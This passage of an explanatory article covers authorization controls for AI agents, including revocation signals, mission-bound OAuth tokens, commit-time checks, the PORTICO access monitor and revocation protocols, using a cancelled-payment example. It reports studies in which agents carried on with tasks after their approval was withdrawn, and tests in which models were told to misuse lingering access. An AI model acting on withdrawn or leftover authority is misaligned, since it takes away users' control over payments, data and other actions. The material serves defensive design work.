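| 15:00 | The payments system sends the batch, and the money leaves the account (the commit) |
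| 15:20 | The token expires |

The check at 14:45 was correct because Dana wanted the payment then, but its result is wrong by 15:00. Here is what happens under three designs.

| Design | A new payment request at 14:55 | The queued payment at 15:00 | If Dana had cancelled at 15:01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | Accepted | Sent | Too late |
| Revocation signal at 14:50 | Refused | Sent, unless the payments system also searches its queue | Too late |
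| Check at commit | May enter the queue, but never leaves it | Stopped | Too late |

A five-minute token would cut off new requests sooner, but it wouldn't affect the queued payment, because the payments system doesn't check the token again at 15:00. A check at commit is the only one of the three designs that would reliably stop the queued payment, even if Dana cancelled a second before the batch left.

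Actions differ greatly in how long they can still be stopped. A payment may be pending for minutes or days, but a read finishes almost at once, so a refusal has to come before it starts.

### Signals about logins, devices and passwords

The second design needs a way for one system to notify another that permission has ended. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, has two standards for this. The Shared Signals Framework sets out how a "transmitter" sends signed notices of security events to a "receiver". The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of the events those notices can report.

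For example, the accounting system might subscribe to events from the company's identity provider, the system that logs staff in. If Dana's laptop fails a security check, the identity provider sends a notice, and the accounting system can end her session without waiting for her token to expire. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight types of event:

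| Event | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Session established, presented or revoked (three types) | A login session has begun, is in use or has ended |
| Token claims change | A fact stated in a token, such as the user's role, has a new value |
| Credential change | Someone has added, changed or removed a password, key or certificate |
| Assurance level change | The user has logged in by a stronger or weaker method |
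| Device compliance change | A device has started or stopped meeting the company's rules |
| Risk level change | A user, device or other subject now looks more or less risky |

None of these events signals that a task is finished. They cover what identity systems can observe, such as a logout, a lost laptop or a changed password. An identity provider doesn't observe the end of an invoice check, because Dana cancels the task in a conversation with her agent and the invoice's status is in the accounting system.

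A company could adapt two of the events. "Session revoked" would stop the agent, but it would also end the agent's other work in that session. "Token claims change" is more promising because it can include the new value of any claim. If the token named the agent's purpose, the identity provider could send this event when the purpose changed. Both systems would have to interpret the claim the same way, and something would still have to notify the identity provider that Dana had cancelled.

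The OpenID Foundation approved both standards as final in September 2025, according to its *Shared Signals Working Group* page. Work on making different companies' products operate together is less advanced. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) covers only three of the events: revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance. That draft went out for final review in July. The working group decided on 15 September to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

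Signals also take time to arrive. Under the draft, a transmitter can push events to the receiver or let the receiver fetch them, and fetching is the default if the receiver doesn't specify a method. A payments system that fetched events every 15 minutes could receive a 14:50 cancellation after the batch had left.

### Credentials that outlive the task

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) describes the underlying problem as a credential that "stays secure while the work it authorizes has quietly become unauthorized". Suppose a finance director lets an agent read confidential figures to prepare a presentation, and the board approves the final version at 14:00. At 14:05 the agent no longer has a reason to read the figures, but it still can. Every check will pass because the token is valid, the agent's role still covers the figures, and there is no security event to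 report.

McGuinness proposes to give the task a record of its own, called a Mission.

1. The agent's software describes the task to the authorization server, including its goal, resources and limits.
2. The server works out the specific permissions the task needs.
3. The user approves them, and the server stores the Mission.
4. Every token for the task carries a reference to the Mission.
5. The server issues or renews tokens only while the Mission is active.

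If Dana's payment were part of a Mission, her cancellation would end the Mission and the agent couldn't get any more tokens. Its existing token might still work until 15:20, because a service that only reads the token won't detect that the Mission has ended. A service can query the authorization server, but the proposal makes this optional. The proposal leaves evaluating each action to a separate layer, which McGuinness says agents need if they take consequential actions on their own.

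Even this proposal has only three basic states, active, revoked and expired, and none for a finished task. A companion draft adds completion as an option, and another would send updates on a Mission's state over Shared Signals. The main proposal is a single-author draft dated July 2026 and is not yet a standard.

### Checking again at the moment of commit

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization. The service that carries out an action must confirm, in the same indivisible step, that somebody still authorizes exactly that action. For Dana's payment, this requires:

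- a live approval for this payment
- the facts that the approval relied on, such as the version of the invoice, still being true
- any required earlier step, such as a manager's signature, being complete
- a match between the payment Dana approved and the one the system is about to send
- no cancellation of the branch of work that produced the request

A complete set of this evidence is a justification, *J*. If 𝒞 contains the available justifications and *x* is the current state together with the exact action, the rule is

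CTA(*x*, 𝒞) ⟺ ∃ *J* ∈ 𝒞 : Valid(*x*, *J*)

A single justification has to satisfy every condition. Suppose Dana approves version 1 of an invoice. The supplier corrects it, she approves version 2, and then she withdraws the second approval but forgets the first. If a system checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version, the payment passes the first check because of the version 1 approval and the second because of the withdrawn one, even though Dana has no live approval for paying version 2. The rule rejects this combination of approvals, but still accepts a payment if someone withdraws one approval and another complete approval remains.

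Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about related faults, since fixed, in the AI agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed. For example, a user approved running a script, and OpenClaw ran it after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such faults are across the industry.

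If separate services handle approvals and payments, one indivisible step can't cover both. The approval service instead issues a reservation, which permits one specific action once and expires quickly. The payments system uses up the reservation as it pays. A reservation can still be used after approval is withdrawn, but only until it expires. If it lasts for *τ* and each clock is wrong by at most *ε*, the payment can happen no later than *τ* + 2*ε* after the approval service issued it. The payments system should therefore ask for the reservation just before 15:00. A half-hour reservation issued at 14:45 would still allow the payment at 15:00 if approval were withdrawn in between.

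Reservations can't be too short either, or some requests won't finish in time. In a test with sixteen workers acting on different records, about 96% of requests finished within a 100-millisecond limit and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. Dana could accept a cancellation arriving a third of a second too late.

### Agents that carry on after a withdrawal

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice a cancellation and stop by themselves, using 18 tasks on simulated services. The agents' instructions said that they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent then received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task without authority and nothing else blocked it.

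| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(The totals for Fable are lower because its provider refused to answer some requests.)

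The first column is partly unfair to the agents, since in more than half of those runs they had no way to find out about the change. But each model also went ahead in at least half of the cases where its ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change. A notice helped a great deal. The status tool helped mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet used it in 12.

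A notice also has to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model sent the change together with its preparation, before any notice could arrive. Dana's agent has the same problem at 14:50. It may have correctly interpreted her cancellation, but the payment is already in someone else's queue.

In another test, agents used OpenHands to fix bugs in real software and then publish the result. The release service withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read the approval. Without a check on the approval at publication, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs, and every version passed its tests. With the check, they published none of the changes to production. In 11 of the 12 runs they used a separately approved staging area instead, which their instructions allowed, and in the other they stopped. A refusal at commit therefore doesn't have to waste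 the agent's work if someone has arranged an alternative.

The zero violations with the check are expected, because the service enforces the same rule that the researcher used to count violations. The experiment does show that successful work and a careful prompt are poor evidence that an agent is still authorized. The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

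It can still refuse too much. When approvals depended on the version of the whole record, a change to a field the agent hadn't read caused 16 refusals across the five models. Dana's company would want the approval to depend on the invoice's amount, supplier and order lines, not on whether somebody had corrected a phone number.

### PORTICO and lingering authority

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines a case in which nobody cancels anything. An agent needs a resource for one part of a job, finishes that part, and keeps the access. PORTICO is a monitor that takes the access away. The main example is a coding agent that has to add a timeout setting to a program.

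1. The agent starts with access to one source file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It asks for some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the written contract for the task doesn't include them.
3. It asks for a second source file, which the contract makes available on request. PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for this file, these uses and this stage of the job.
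4. The agent edits the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the options the agent sees.
6. The agent tries the old handle again, and PORTICO refuses.

Step 5 supplies an event that CAEP lacks, a reliable notice that part of a task is finished. The notice comes from a test that PORTICO started itself, and PORTICO ignores any statement by the model that it has completed the step. Many office tasks have no such test, but Dana's company could close access to the supplier's contract when the agent files its report, an event the accounting system can record.

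To isolate the effect of closing access, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never took it back. Both versions completed all ten runs of one test. Afterward, the agent could reread the temporary file in all ten runs without closure and in none with PORTICO. In six other cases, a model received instructions to use its old access to change a file, alter a code repository or contact an outside server. All six attempts succeeded without closure, and none did with PORTICO. The tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't estimate how often agents would misuse leftover access.

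Agents completed fewer runs under PORTICO's tighter security. On a set of coding tasks that required extra access, they completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools. In a separate set of runs on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 when access stayed open until the end. Some contracts closed access too early or had no way to reopen it, and some models didn't request it again. All 42 PORTICO runs stayed within their contracts, including the 11 that agents didn't complete. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write a contract.

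PORTICO also needs a check at commit that verifies the handle again immediately before the request takes effect. If the agent has already sent a request when the tests pass, removing the handle from the agent's options does not stop that request.

### Work that continues in other systems

An agent that runs for days may have given tasks to sub-agents, scheduled jobs for the night, or passed on credentials. Stopping the agent's own program doesn't stop those tasks and jobs or revoke the credentials.

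Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that a task can continue after the usual signs that it has been cancelled. Suppose Dana's agent has handed a task to a sub-agent through a queue. Even after the sub-agent's service acknowledges her cancellation, the authorization server revokes the token, and the original program exits, the sub-agent can still pick up the message and act on it. The Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, both treat a cancellation as a request that the other side tries to honour.

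Shutting down the sub-agent isn't always right either, since it may also be working for a colleague who hasn't cancelled anything. Zhu and Wang therefore aim for "root-scoped quiescence", a state in which a given grant can no longer cause new effects, whatever else is running.

1. The company makes a **cut**. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate anything new under Dana's old grant. The cut also freezes a list of the messages already on their way.
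2. Each service that can produce an effect installs a **fence**, after which it refuses any action under the old grant.
3. The services account for all remaining work. Each item must have ended, have a receipt showing that the service accepted it before the fence, or have moved to someone else's valid grant.
4. The services match every message that one system sent with a record of what became of it.
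5. A verifier reports "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

The move in step 3 protects the colleague by letting shared work continue under the colleague's own grant, if that grant fully covers the work. The sub-agent can't continue the work just by removing Dana's name from the record.

Many outside services will offer no way to install a fence or ask what is still pending. For those services, the protocol returns the third verdict, "indeterminate", and doesn't change it to a success after a timeout.

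Zhu and Wang tested a version that ran entirely on one computer and contacted no real services. In the central comparison, a worker had already scheduled an action when the cancellation arrived.

| Response | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged, nothing more | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Cut without a fence | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Cut and fence | Refused in 2 of 2 |
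| Cut and fence, then a restart or a process with old data | Refused in 2 of 2 |

All 17 cases in the full set ended as the design predicted. Because there are so few cases, all written for this design, the results are best read as a demonstration of its logic. A cut stops authority from spreading, but only a fence stops an action already on its way. The results don't show how many payment providers or queues could support a fence.

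But the fence might not stop Dana's payment. Zhu and Wang treat an action as committed at the last point where a service decides whether to allow it. If the payments system made its final decision at 14:45, the payment counts as accepted before the fence. It would get a receipt, the verifier could report "quiescent", and the money would still leave at 15:00. To stop the payment, the system would have to decide again whether to allow it when sending the batch, as in commit-time authorization.

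### What the agent has already read

None of the three mechanisms can take back information that has already been disclosed. Commit-time authorization does not cover earlier disclosures, and root-scoped quiescence does not erase them. With PORTICO, a closed file's name and any text the agent has read can remain in the conversation.

The agent can therefore still use the prices it has read in another supplier's contract after its access to that contract ends. Usage control and purpose labels leave the same gap. Flow labels could keep the prices out of a message to an outsider, but only if the company labelled the contract before the agent read it.

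Starting a new session with an empty history is more thorough than deleting sentences from the old one, but it also discards useful work. It doesn't remove notes the agent has saved to long-term memory or reports it has already delivered. A sub-agent that received the contract has its own history, perhaps on another company's servers. A fence can make the sub-agent's credentials useless, but the sub-agent can still read the contract text in its history without them. Dana's company can ask the other company to delete the text, but usually can't verify that it has.

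### Prevention, compensation and audit

After the commit, what remains is compensation, which tries to repair the result, and audit, which establishes what happened.

| | The payment | The other suppliers' contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The payments system drops it from the queue before 15:00 | The accounting system refuses the read |
| Compensation | The supplier sends the money back | The company deletes the copies it can find |
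| Audit | The log shows a payment after a cancellation | The log shows which contracts the agent opened |

Compensation often repairs only part of the damage. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that gets a refund for a credential that may still work. Their design quarantines anything an agent acquires until a separate decision allows its use, and checks permission again at each later use. A refund of Dana's payment depends on the supplier's cooperation, and if the money went to whoever wrote the note in the invoice, there may be nobody to ask to return it.

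A company can make more actions preventable by delaying the commit. The 15 minutes in the queue gave Dana time to change her mind, and an email system can hold outgoing messages for a minute for the same reason. The delay applies to every payment and message, including the great majority that nobody wants to cancel. It therefore makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, and it doesn't help with reading.

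An audit is useful only if the log includes the relevant facts. An ordinary access log for Dana's session would show a valid token at 14:45 and a completed payment at 15:00, with no sign of a problem. If each token referred to its task, as McGuinness proposes, and the company recorded when Dana cancelled, an auditor could see that the payment went out ten minutes after the cancellation.
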